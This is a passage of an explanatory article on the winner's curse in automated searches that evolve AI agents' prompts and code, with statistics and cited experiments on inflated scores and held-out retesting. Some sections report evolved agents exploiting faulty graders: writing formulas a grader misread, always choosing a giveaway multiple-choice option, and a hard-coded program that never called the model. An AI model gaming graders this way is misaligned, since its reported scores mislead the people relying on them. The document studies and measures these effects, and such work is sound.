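The highest score can be a bad guide when some variants have had much less testing than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's online introduction, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and shows 50. The other nine have random errors of up to about 20 coins in either direction, and show 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of those boxes actually hold 45 coins, so choosing the box labelled 60 yields five fewer coins than choosing the one labelled 50.

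Agent searches often test some variants on many more tasks than others. Hu and Tang note, for example, that Darwin Gödel Machine and Huxley-Gödel Machine both evaluate variants on progressively larger sets of tasks. Suppose that 80 variants all have a true success rate of 40%, and that half have attempted 10 tasks and the other half 60. In more than 99% of such searches, the top score belongs to a variant that has attempted only 10 tasks.

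Ranking by score can therefore reverse the right order when true success rates differ. Suppose the average is 40% and the spread is 5 points, as in the running example, and one variant passes 7 of 10 tasks (70%) while another passes 33 of 60 (55%). For 10 tasks, h is only 0.10, so the first variant's expected true success rate is 40 + 0.10 × 30, or 43%. For 60 tasks, h is 0.39, so the second's is 40 + 0.39 × 15, or about 46%.

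Even when all variants are tested on the same number of tasks, the top scorer can be the wrong choice if the variants come from sources of different quality. Suppose one proposer's variants have an average true success rate of 45% and another's average 35%, both with a spread of 5 points. After 60 tasks each, a variant from the weaker proposer scores 57% and one from the stronger proposer scores 55%. Their expected true success rates are about 44% and 49%, so the lower scorer is again the better choice.

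A search can go wrong even with a single candidate, because it records a change only when the candidate beats the incumbent. Suppose the two variants run on the same 60 tasks and get different results on a fifth of them, which makes the standard error of the difference in their scores 5.8 points. A candidate that is truly worse by one standard error still has about a 16% chance of scoring higher. Hu and Tang calculate that when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. The search then records an average improvement of about 3 points, although the agent has become 5.8 points worse. These mistakes matter most when the majority of proposals are harmful.

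### Luck that all variants share

The running example assumes that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. In most searches, though, all variants attempt the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises every score and leaves the order roughly the same. A grading fault that added 5 points to every score would not change the order at all. Errors that all variants share equally make the reported score wrong, but they do not contribute to the winner's curse because they give no variant an advantage.

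Smith and Winkler show how picking the highest estimate creates bias, using two options of equal true value. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is inflated on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them introduces no bias.

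The e used to calculate the winner's curse should therefore include only the luck that differs between variants. If the 80 variants attempt the same 60 tasks, and any two of them get different results on about a fifth of those tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 5.8 points. Each variant then contributes 5.8 / √2, or 4.1 points, of separate noise. With e at 4.1 instead of 6.3, h rises from 0.39 to 0.60. The expected top score falls from 59.5% to 55.7%, while the winner's expected true success rate rises from 47.6% to 49.4%. Using a shared task list nearly halves the inflation, from 11.9 points to 6.3, and leads to a better choice with the same number of task runs.

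The shared luck still affects the score the search reports. Its standard deviation in this example is about 4.8 points, so the top score could easily come out near 51% or 60% depending on the task list. This error would average zero over many random lists, unlike the error from a grading fault.

An error shared by several variants cancels only when those variants are compared with each other. Hu and Tang's loops compare all four candidates with the same incumbent. If luck has raised the incumbent's score by 5 points, all four gains are measured as 5 points too low. This does not change the candidates' order, but a candidate that is truly better than the incumbent may fail to replace it. In their experiments, between 44% and 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain was specific to the candidate, and all four candidates shared the rest.

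## How large the overstatement is in practice

The inflation of 6 to 12 points in the running example depends on an invented spread of true success rates. In real searches, researchers measure the inflation by scoring variants again on held-out tasks.

The overstatement is reported in two ways. A variant's inflation is its score on the search set minus its score on held-out tasks. The overstated gain of a search is the final variant's improvement over the starting variant on the search set minus its improvement on held-out tasks. If an easy search set raises the scores of the starting and final variants equally, the increase adds to the final variant's inflation but cancels out of the overstated gain.

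### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured both quantities in loops where a language model rewrites its own instruction. Their main study used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model received its current instruction and four tasks it had failed, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The search set stayed the same throughout each run.

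On the TREC tasks, the model sorts questions into 50 categories by type of answer. On Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. GSM8K contains school math problems. Hu and Tang held out 600 items for each.

In their first experiments, the failed tasks shown to the model came from the search set, so a larger search set also gave the model more varied examples to learn from. For the main study they took these examples from a separate pool, so that the size of the search set affected only the measurements. They also wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and repeated every search eight times. With greedy acceptance, which lets the best rewrite replace the incumbent whenever it scores higher, the averages in percentage points were:

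| Model and task | Inflation, 16 search items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 search items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 search items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The fall was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

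In the Banking77 runs with 16 items, the score on the search set rose by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is well within the noise.

If variants are equally good, testing them on sixteen times as many items should cut the inflation to a quarter. On GSM8K it fell to a quarter and on Banking77 to a fifth. On TREC it fell to less than a tenth, although the values for 256 items are uncertain by almost a point. TREC was the only task on which the loops found large real improvements, so luck may have made up less of the winners' leads there.

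A larger search set produced better instructions on TREC, where the held-out gain rose by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the true difference could easily be zero. Better measurement can only help a search choose among the improvements the proposer offers, and Hu and Tang found that most rewrites after the first made the instruction worse.

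They also pooled 151 runs with 16 search items, including some with newer models and some with stricter acceptance rules. The average real gain was 6.2 points, and the search-set scores overstated it by 10.8 points.

### Checking the formula on first replacements

The formula for the winner's curse assumes that no earlier decision has used the search set. In these loops, that is true only in the first generation, so Hu and Tang tested the formula on the 72 runs that replaced their starting instruction in that generation. They used separate pilot runs to estimate the average real effect of a rewrite and how much that effect varies, and they used each run's own results to estimate the noise.

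| Search items | Predicted overstated gain | Measured overstated gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The predicted and measured averages agree well, but the errors are larger for particular tasks. For the 1.5B model with 16 items, the prediction was 5.9 points on TREC, where the measured value was 1.9, and 7.0 on Banking77, where it was 12.9. Each of these figures rests on only four to six replacements. Hu and Tang also did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

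### A newer model and a better starting point

An agent that starts from a one-sentence instruction has much more room to improve than most agents in use. Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with the newer model Qwen3.5-4B and found that nearly all of the real gain came in the first generation. They then restarted the loop from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced.

With 16 search items, scores on those items rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. Scores on held-out items changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points, so the apparent progress was almost entirely luck. With 256 search items, scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points on the search items and by 4.6 and 2.0 on held-out items. These figures are averages over eight runs. Hu and Tang added four of the runs after seeing the results of the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

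This case is probably closer to tuning an agent that already works. The real improvements still available are small, but the noise is about as large as before, so luck can account for most or all of the measured gain.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. In GEPA, a language model reads examples of failures and rewrites the instruction. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which it reuses throughout the run. MIPROv2 writes a batch of instructions at the start, then uses the results so far to decide which to test next. For both, the validation set is the search set.

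Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. Each result below is an average over five runs, in percentage points. GEPA could use up to 1,000 scored attempts, and MIPROv2 had 24 rounds of testing.

| Optimizer and task | Measured gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
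| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items on TREC, GEPA's validation scores showed about twice the real gain. On Banking77, they showed a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was about 1 point. GEPA's developers reported accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures do not mean that its published results are wrong.

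Searching for longer increased the apparent gain on TREC but not the real one. In new runs with 16 items and 2,250 scored attempts, GEPA collected 91 candidates on average, and the measured gain was 45.0 points while the held-out gain was 18.5. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts from the number of candidates and the noise. One reason may be that GEPA builds new candidates from ones that already did well on the same validation items, so the pool has already been shaped by selection.

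The larger validation set roughly doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain on TREC, with an improvement in all five runs, but it did not help GEPA. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same batch of instructions in both cases, so better measurement led to better choices. For GEPA, the extra measurement used up part of a fixed budget, and with 256 items it had found only three candidates after 1,000 attempts.

These experiments changed only an instruction and used fixed rules to grade the answers. None involved an agent or a coding task. An agent's results vary more from run to run, and Hu and Tang expect this extra noise to make the winner's curse larger if the variants differ in quality by the same amount.

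### A coding agent on Polyglot

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on Polyglot allows a similar comparison for a coding agent. The search tested its more promising variants on 50 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting agent and the best agent on the full 225-task benchmark.

| | 50 search tasks | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14.0% | 14.2% |
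| Best agent | 38.0% | 30.7% |
| Gain (points) | 24.0 | 16.5 |

Nearly a third of the measured gain disappeared. The remaining gain of 16.5 points is more than four standard errors on 225 tasks, so the agent clearly improved.

The best agent's score fell by 7.3 points. If its true success rate is 30.7%, a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of

√(0.307 × 0.693 / 50) = 0.065,

or 6.5 points. The fall is therefore only 1.1 standard errors, and an agent chosen in advance would score 38% or more on 50 tasks about one time in six. A fall of this size is what the winner's curse would lead one to expect, but a single case cannot show that selection caused it.

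The search may also have fitted the agent to those 50 tasks, since the proposer reads logs of tasks that the parent failed. An unusually easy sample is a less likely explanation, because the starting agent scored almost the same on both sets. But its score on the 50 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so an easy sample is still possible.

The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, which probably makes the drop look smaller than it is. If the best agent again passed 19 of them, it passed about 50 of the other 175, a success rate of 29% on tasks outside the search set.

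### Retesting agents on the same tasks

Zeng and colleagues separated luck in the runs from the other explanations by retesting agents on the same tasks used to select them. They examined Terminal-Bench searches by GEPA and by SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a document of written advice for the agent. There were two models and eight searches for each combination of method and model. During a search, each version of the agent attempted each of 18 validation tasks once.

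According to those scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on average, depending on the method and model. Zeng and colleagues then ran every version about eight more times on each of the same 18 tasks, and the average change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. The searches had mostly kept versions that happened to have good runs. Easy tasks could not have caused the difference, because the tasks were the same, and agents specialised in those tasks would have done well on them again.

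Searches that accept many small changes can build up a large overstatement. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) describes a search over software for answering questions about videos. One version of the search gained 13.9 points on its validation data but only 3.5 on held-out data. Across the versions tried, at least 94% of the early replacements had gains within the 95% margin of error, and they gained less than one point each on average.

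The overstatement can also be small. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026), a language model writes and revises programs that train ordinary machine-learning models. Over 611 comparisons between a first program and the final one, the median gain was 3.21 points on the data that guided the search and 2.95 on held-out data. The held-out result improved in 586 of the comparisons. A likely reason for the small gap is that such a program's score can come from many predictions on a dataset, with no language model adding variation between runs.

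### What an unchanged model appears to gain

Another way to measure how much luck contributes is to run the same tests on an unchanged system and the supposedly improved one. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for models that train on their own answers, which changes the model's weights instead of its scaffold. Researchers in that field sometimes count a problem as a new ability if the model never solved it before training and solved it at least once afterwards.

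Xu, Yan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems, then repeated the test without training the model. In the first test, it failed every attempt at 25 of the problems. In the second, it solved seven of those 25 (28%), each in exactly one of the 128 attempts. Over 110 comparisons between tests of the untrained model, the overall share of previously failed problems that it solved was 17.6%. For models that had trained on their own answers, the share was between 16.7% and 36.4%, which is within the range that the untrained model produced by chance.

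The statistic starts from the problems on which the model did worst, and some of those results were bad luck. They tend to improve on a second test for the same reason that the top scorer's result tends to get worse.

### When the grader is at fault

A gain can also disappear because the grader was rewarding the wrong thing. Testing an agent on new tasks with the same grader removes the winner's curse from its score but does not reveal this problem, because the agent can exploit the grader in the same way on the new tasks.

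Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains on 12 benchmarks, using three models. They read the evolved instructions, picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added only that rule to the starting agent. Among the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

Zeng and colleagues found a flaw in how eight of the 12 benchmarks had been set up or graded. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader read spreadsheet cells without calculating their formulas, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. Evolution raised the score of GPT-5.6 Luna from 35.3% to 73.7%. The unevolved agent reached 75.2% with one extra instruction to write computed values instead of formulas. When they corrected the grader, the unevolved agent scored 69.4% without that instruction, and the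 best evolved agents scored 75.3%.

On LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, 85 of the 177 questions include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option is the right answer whenever it appears, so an agent that always chooses it can gain many points without doing any mathematics.

After Zeng and colleagues repaired the benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. With the original graders, the agents did score higher and would have done so again on new tasks, but the scores no longer measured the intended ability. More careful measurement with those graders would therefore not have produced this fall.

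Some large gains were real. On HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by finding and combining several articles, gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair because the evolved agents found more of the relevant articles. In the household simulation, two methods that rewrite the agent's code gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points.

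In their audit, Zeng and colleagues chose each sentence after reading the evolved instructions, so the test shows that one sentence is enough to produce most of a gain, but not that the other instructions are useless. They also looked for the largest gains, so their results do not show how often smaller gains depend on a faulty grader.

### Shortcuts, extra attempts and what remains

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to divide the gains of evolved agents among their causes. An AI agent, with human checks, looked for code or instructions that exploited patterns in the benchmark and switched off any it found. The resulting drop in score measured how much of the gain came from such shortcuts. The researchers also gave the original agent as much computing time per task as the evolved one, to see how much that alone would help.

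In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted on average for 54% of the gain and extra computing time for 14%. In the most extreme example, from the household simulation, the evolved "agent" was a 503-line program that never called the language model and solved every task in the search set with hard-coded rules about where objects usually are. Held-out tasks built from the same templates may not expose a program like this.

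Extra attempts alone can make a search look productive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared evolving an agent with rerunning the original on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Averaged over three models, the original agent solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt, and the evolved agent solved 69.7%. At least one of the five versions tried during evolution solved 79.0% of tasks, but five attempts by the original agent reached 82.0% on the same measure.

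Evolution did better on long games, where the agent has to adapt to unfamiliar rules and gets more detailed feedback. With equal budgets, changing the agent separately for each game improved results by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on EdgeBench, compared with an unchanged agent that kept revising its attempts.

The gain that remains after removing shortcuts and extra computing time can still be partly luck. On SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues found few shortcuts, and for two models they classed the whole gain (8.3 and 12.5 points) as potentially general improvement. Both evolved agents then did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The significance test had compared each evolved agent with the original on the same tasks used to select it, so it did not correct for the winner's curse.

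## What happens when each winner becomes the next parent

In a search with many generations, an overrated winner affects later generations as well as the final report. It becomes the incumbent, so the proposer edits it and later candidates have to beat its score. These errors can add up until the agent is worse than when it started, or they can stop the search from accepting anything new. Which happens depends largely on whether each generation uses new tasks or the same ones.

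### Getting worse while recording gains

Hu and Tang analyse a case in which every candidate's true score is d points below the incumbent's and each generation uses fresh tasks. Greedy acceptance still replaces the incumbent whenever a candidate scores higher by chance. If that happens with probability p in each generation, the agent loses p × d points per generation on average. The search records each loss as a gain because it accepts only candidates that scored higher.

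Suppose the proposer writes one candidate per generation, always 2 points worse than the incumbent. Both attempt 60 new tasks and get different results on a fifth of them. The candidate then scores higher about 31% of the time. Over 20 generations, the search accepts about six candidates, and the agent loses about 12 points. The recorded gains average about 4.5 points per accepted candidate, so they total about 28 points.

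Writing more candidates speeds up the decline. If the proposer writes four such candidates per generation and the best scorer is compared with the incumbent, the chance of a replacement rises to about 60%. Testing on more tasks helps, but slowly. With one candidate, increasing the number of tasks from 60 to 240 lowers the chance from 31% to 22%.

Slightly harmful changes can do more total damage than very harmful ones because they are selected more often. A candidate that is 10 points worse wins less than 3% of the time on 60 tasks, which lowers the agent's score by about 0.3 points per generation on average. Candidates that are 2 points worse lower it by 0.6. Hu and Tang compare this drift to population genetics, where slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance.

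Real proposals vary in quality, and one good change can make up for several bad ones. Hu and Tang scored every candidate from some of their instruction-rewriting runs on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On the question-sorting task TREC, 75% to 100% of first rewrites helped, depending on the models. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. These shares are approximate because each measured effect has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

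They then used these candidates to simulate single decisions, drawing new items for each one. With 16 items, greedy acceptance made a change in 44% of decisions, and 58% of those changes were harmful. The average decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. With 128 items, the average decision raised it by 0.50 points. These averages include the first generation, so the averages for later generations alone were probably worse.

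### A lucky score that later candidates must beat

Most searches reuse one list of tasks and the incumbent's stored score, which limits how many false improvements they can accept. Each accepted candidate must pass at least one more task than the one before, so a search that starts with 24 passes out of 60 can make at most 36 replacements.

However, the incumbent's luck now stays in the comparison, so a lucky score can block helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose an incumbent with a true success rate of 40% had lucky runs and scored 50% on 60 tasks. Suppose also that the tasks are a fair sample and luck in the runs gives each score a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A candidate with a true success rate of 45% would beat an incumbent scored at its true 40% about 82% of the time, but it beats this one only about 10% of the time. A candidate with a true rate of 35% would beat the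 accurately scored incumbent about 10% of the time, but it almost never beats this one.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It depends on later candidates not sharing the incumbent's luck. If the task list happens to suit the incumbent's approach, a candidate that keeps most of that approach will also benefit, so the incumbent's high score will be less of an obstacle.

In their main study, the incumbent's inflation grew over the generations. These are the averages for greedy acceptance, in percentage points, after subtracting the starting instruction's own inflation:

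| Search items | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Most of the rise came early. When a candidate replaced an incumbent that had won on the same 16 items, its measured gain was 5.2 points too high on average. A model that assumes fresh items for every decision predicts an overestimate of 9.7 points. Lock-in could explain the difference, since part of a new winner's luck only cancels the luck of the incumbent it beats.

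In the runs where every candidate had a held-out score, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the search set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share that improved by more than 1.8 points on the held-out set, about the standard error of that measurement, fell nearly as steeply, from 32% to 2.3%. The loops may therefore have stopped mainly because good rewrites had run out. The share with any held-out improvement fell much less, from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the search rejected many helpful changes. But most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, and some may not have been improvements at all.

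Hu and Tang also compared reused and fresh items directly, in three runs of each kind on TREC with 64 items per generation:

| | Reused items | Fresh items each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes, all three runs | 16 | 33 |
| Share of accepted changes that were harmful | 25% | 39% |
| Average held-out gain (points) | 21.3 | 14.4 |

Fresh items led to twice as many changes and a smaller final gain. A high bar may therefore be useful when most proposals are harmful, but the evidence is weak. The difference in harmful shares could easily be due to chance, and the fresh-item runs also had fewer usable candidates per generation (2.3 versus 3.1). Hu and Tang say their results are consistent with lock-in but do not isolate it as the cause.

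Zeng and colleagues saw searches stall in a similar way when they used SkillOpt-Lite on Terminal-Bench. With one run per validation task, an ordinary version of a skill (a document of advice) would sometimes score as high as 80% by luck and become the incumbent. No later version could beat that score, so the search stalled within four rounds.

With every candidate's score averaged over 16 runs per task, the final agents' average test score across 16 searches rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The extra runs reduced the noise in the candidates' scores as well as the incumbent's, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to removing lucky incumbents. Averaging also took 16 times as much validation testing.

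### Re-testing the incumbent

A remedy that takes fewer runs is to give only the incumbent a new score in each generation. In the example of the incumbent that scored 50% with a true rate of 40%, the new score would average 40%. The candidate with a true rate of 45% would then win about 74% of the time instead of 10%. Re-testing the incumbent adds a quarter to the number of runs when there are four candidates per generation, and doubles it when there is one.

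Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution through random changes and selection, have considered for years whether to keep a solution's first score or measure it again. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls the first option "single-evaluation" and the second "re-evaluation", which repeats the measurement whenever the algorithm needs the score. The paper notes that re-evaluation can smooth out noise but takes more time, and that its usefulness was not yet clear.

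Re-evaluation later became a common assumption in mathematical work on noisy evolution. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018), for example, re-evaluates the parents in every iteration. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) explains that without re-evaluation, a parent can keep a score that was too high, and the search may then get stuck for a long time because all the parent's offspring look worse.

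*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) argues against re-scoring the parent in an algorithm that keeps one parent and makes one new candidate at a time. An earlier analysis by Sudholt had indicated that this algorithm tolerates very little noise if it re-scores the parent in every generation. Each time a good parent is re-scored, it may get a bad score by chance, and one bad score can be enough for a worse candidate to replace it.

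In the example, the candidate at 35% wins about 18% of the time when the incumbent gets a new score every generation, compared with 10% when the incumbent's score is accurate. Re-testing removes much of the lock-in but brings back some of the drift. A search can reduce both by averaging the incumbent's scores instead of using only the latest one. If the first score was 10 points too high, averaging it with four more tests reduces the expected excess to 2 points. Leaving out that first score, which won the incumbent its place, removes the expected excess entirely.

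Re-testing an incumbent on the same tasks corrects its score only if results vary between runs, as agents' results usually do. In Hu and Tang's two classification tasks, however, repeating a test of the starting instruction changed at most 1.5% of the answers, so nearly all the luck came from which items were in the search set. Correcting an incumbent's score in those tasks would require new items.

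Some automated searches have adopted repeated testing on their own. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe an AI agent that searches for better programs and can revise its own search procedure. On five of 21 tasks, it began ranking programs by the average of several measurements. One of these tasks was to speed up code for graphics processors, where measured speeds varied by about 5% in either direction. The best program went from 3.29 to 5.93 times the speed of the reference code. The agent also changed how it chose parents and combined programs, so repeated measurement may account for only part of that gain.

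### Choosing among 100 candidates

Lock-in and drift both involve a series of decisions. Zeng and colleagues also studied single decisions, using large pools of candidates that no search had filtered. They first tested whether a proposer writes anything worth keeping. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 100 skills after studying 78 runs on 10 Terminal-Bench tasks. An agent then used each skill 16 times on each of 10 other tasks, for 16,000 runs in total.

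With a two-hour limit per run, the average success rate was 49.2%. The best skill reached 57.5% and the worst 41.9%. That range alone is weak evidence that the skills really differ, because a score from 160 runs can have a standard error of up to 4 points. With an error that large, the best of 100 equally good skills would score about 10 points above the average by chance.

Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the pool with simulations in which all 100 skills were equally good. They estimated the best skill's success rate on each task, which averaged 61.8% for the real pool and 58.4% for the simulated ones. Luck can explain most of the apparent rise from 49.2%, but the remaining 3.4 points suggest that some skills really were better. This excess depends on a setting in the statistical model. Other values gave between 2.2 and 6.4 points, and at 2.2 points the uncertainty ranges overlapped.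 The calculation also lets every task use a different skill, which a search for one general agent cannot do.

A second pool of 100 skills was used to test whether common selection methods can find the better ones. The agent attempted each of 11 tasks 8 to 15 times with each skill. The selection methods used only the first run or the first two, and the remaining runs were used to measure quality. Random choice picks the better of two skills 50% of the time. Choosing by the result of one run picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, and the rules that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA use did so 48.6% of the time when given two runs. Language models that read the record of the first run were right 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

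This is a severe test, because one pass/fail result carries very little information. If two skills differ by δ in their true success rates on a task, and the selector tries each once and breaks ties at random, it picks the better one with probability

1/2 + δ/2.

Even if one skill is truly 10 points better than another, a selector that compares them on a single task has only a 55% chance of picking it. Adding up results over many tasks improves the odds, provided the same skill tends to be better on most of them. If two skills share 18 tasks, get different results on a fifth of them and truly differ by 5 points, the better one comes out ahead about two-thirds of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

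The experiment with 100 skills therefore does not prove that selection in a whole search is no better than chance. The searches that Zeng and colleagues retested are closer to normal use, since every version had attempted 18 validation tasks, but their recorded gains also disappeared on retesting. Selection in those searches used many more results than the selectors in the pool experiment, but it was still too unreliable to produce lasting progress.

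### Why runs of one method end up far apart

Independent runs of a search start from the same agent and then accept different changes. If many of those changes are lucky rather than good, the agents drift apart in true quality. Suppose each accepted change moves the true success rate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. After four changes, the true success rates across runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, because the variances of independent steps add.

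Zeng and colleagues estimated this spread between runs in the retested searches, after subtracting the noise of the retests. It was zero at the start, because every run started with the same agent. By the last round, its standard deviation was 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model. They attribute the spread to selection errors that build up from round to round.

Selection errors are probably not the only reason runs diverge. Two runs would differ even with perfect selection, because the proposer writes different candidates in each. Trace2Skill merges all its proposed edits into one skill without using scores to choose among them. In Zeng and colleagues' measurements on the household simulation, its runs had a standard deviation in true quality of 1.5 to 5.7 points, depending on the model, compared with 1.8 to 6.6 for SkillOpt-Lite, which does select by score. Variation in what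 the proposer writes can therefore produce differences of this size without any selection.

Whatever their cause, such differences make it hard to say which search method is better. Each run of a method produces a different agent, and each test of that agent adds more noise. If τ is the standard deviation of true quality between runs and σ is the standard deviation between tests of one agent, the number of runs needed for each method is

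N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference between the methods' averages and each final agent gets one test. The constants are the same as in the earlier formula for comparing two variants.

To find a typical Δ, Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on agent search. The proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an error estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run of the search. A single run with a single test typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench, and the formula then gives 23 runs per method. The other benchmarks need fewer:

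| Benchmark | Runs per method for a 1.2-point difference | For 3.4 points | For 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| Questions on Treasury documents | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| Household simulation | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Testing each final agent many times reduces the testing noise, σ, but not τ, the variation in the agents from run to run. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the noise comes from testing, this would cut the number of runs needed to detect a 3.4-point difference from 23 to about 3. In the household simulation, the number needed would fall only from 19 to about 9, because the agents differ more from run to run.

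With one run and one test per method, the top scorer among four methods has the highest long-run average only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, against 25% for a random guess. On the other three benchmarks, the top scorer has the highest long-run average 51% to 73% of the time. But a wrong choice on Terminal-Bench may not reduce performance much. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three of the four methods averaged between 71.9% and 73.5% over all their runs, and the agent they started from averaged 72.4%.

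### Is the bottleneck proposing or selecting?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that agent search does propose improvements but stalls because it cannot identify them. Few rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops help, which seems to suggest the opposite. If up to 96% of later proposals are no improvement, a better proposer would appear to be the more urgent need.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different stages of a search. The pools of 100 skills contained only first attempts at improving an agent that no search had changed yet. Only about 30% (±14 points) of the skills in the second pool were worse than the starting agent. Hu and Tang's first rewrites on TREC were mostly helpful too, and the share of helpful rewrites was low only once the loop was editing an instruction it had already improved. Good proposals may be common at the start of a search and rare later, but the pools provide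 no data on later stages.

A low share of good proposals does not rule out progress either. In Hu and Tang's simulated decisions, a perfect selector, which accepts the best candidate only if it is a real improvement, would have gained 1.4 points per decision from the same candidates on which greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points. Even with 128 items, greedy acceptance gained only 0.5 points per decision, about a third of the possible gain.

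But better proposals also helped. When the larger model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model on TREC, the average held-out gains rose at every size of search set:

| Proposer | 16 search items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 32.2 | 32.8 |

Using the stronger proposer with 16 items added about 12 points, and keeping the weaker one but using 256 items added about 10. The stronger proposer's first rewrites were better on average, but after the first generation its rewrites helped only slightly more often than those of the weaker, smaller model (9% against 8% on TREC). On the other two tasks, sorting bank messages and solving school math problems, neither a stronger proposer nor a larger search set brought the average gain above 4 points.

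A change worth 20 points is easy to recognise even in a noisy test, and searches in the household simulation found changes that large. The improvements available in the Terminal-Bench pool seem to have been worth only a few points, which a search can miss either because its tests are too noisy or because its proposals are too conservative. Zeng and colleagues accept that larger improvements would help, as well as more precise measurement. Their results are good evidence that selection limits progress on Terminal-Bench, where averaging 16 runs per task raised the final score by 3 points. They do not show that finding good changes to propose is no obstacle in general.

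## Correcting scores by shrinking them toward the average

A search can roughly correct its scores without running more tasks by moving each score toward the average for all the variants. Scores based on fewer task runs move further. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

### From a score to an expected success rate

If most variants in a search have true success rates near 40%, and few are above 50%, a variant that passes 60% of its runs has probably been lucky. Bayesian statistics formalizes this reasoning, starting with a prior, the probability distribution of true success rates among the variants. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with one variant's results to give the posterior, the distribution of that variant's true success rate given those results. The mean of the posterior then replaces the variant's score.

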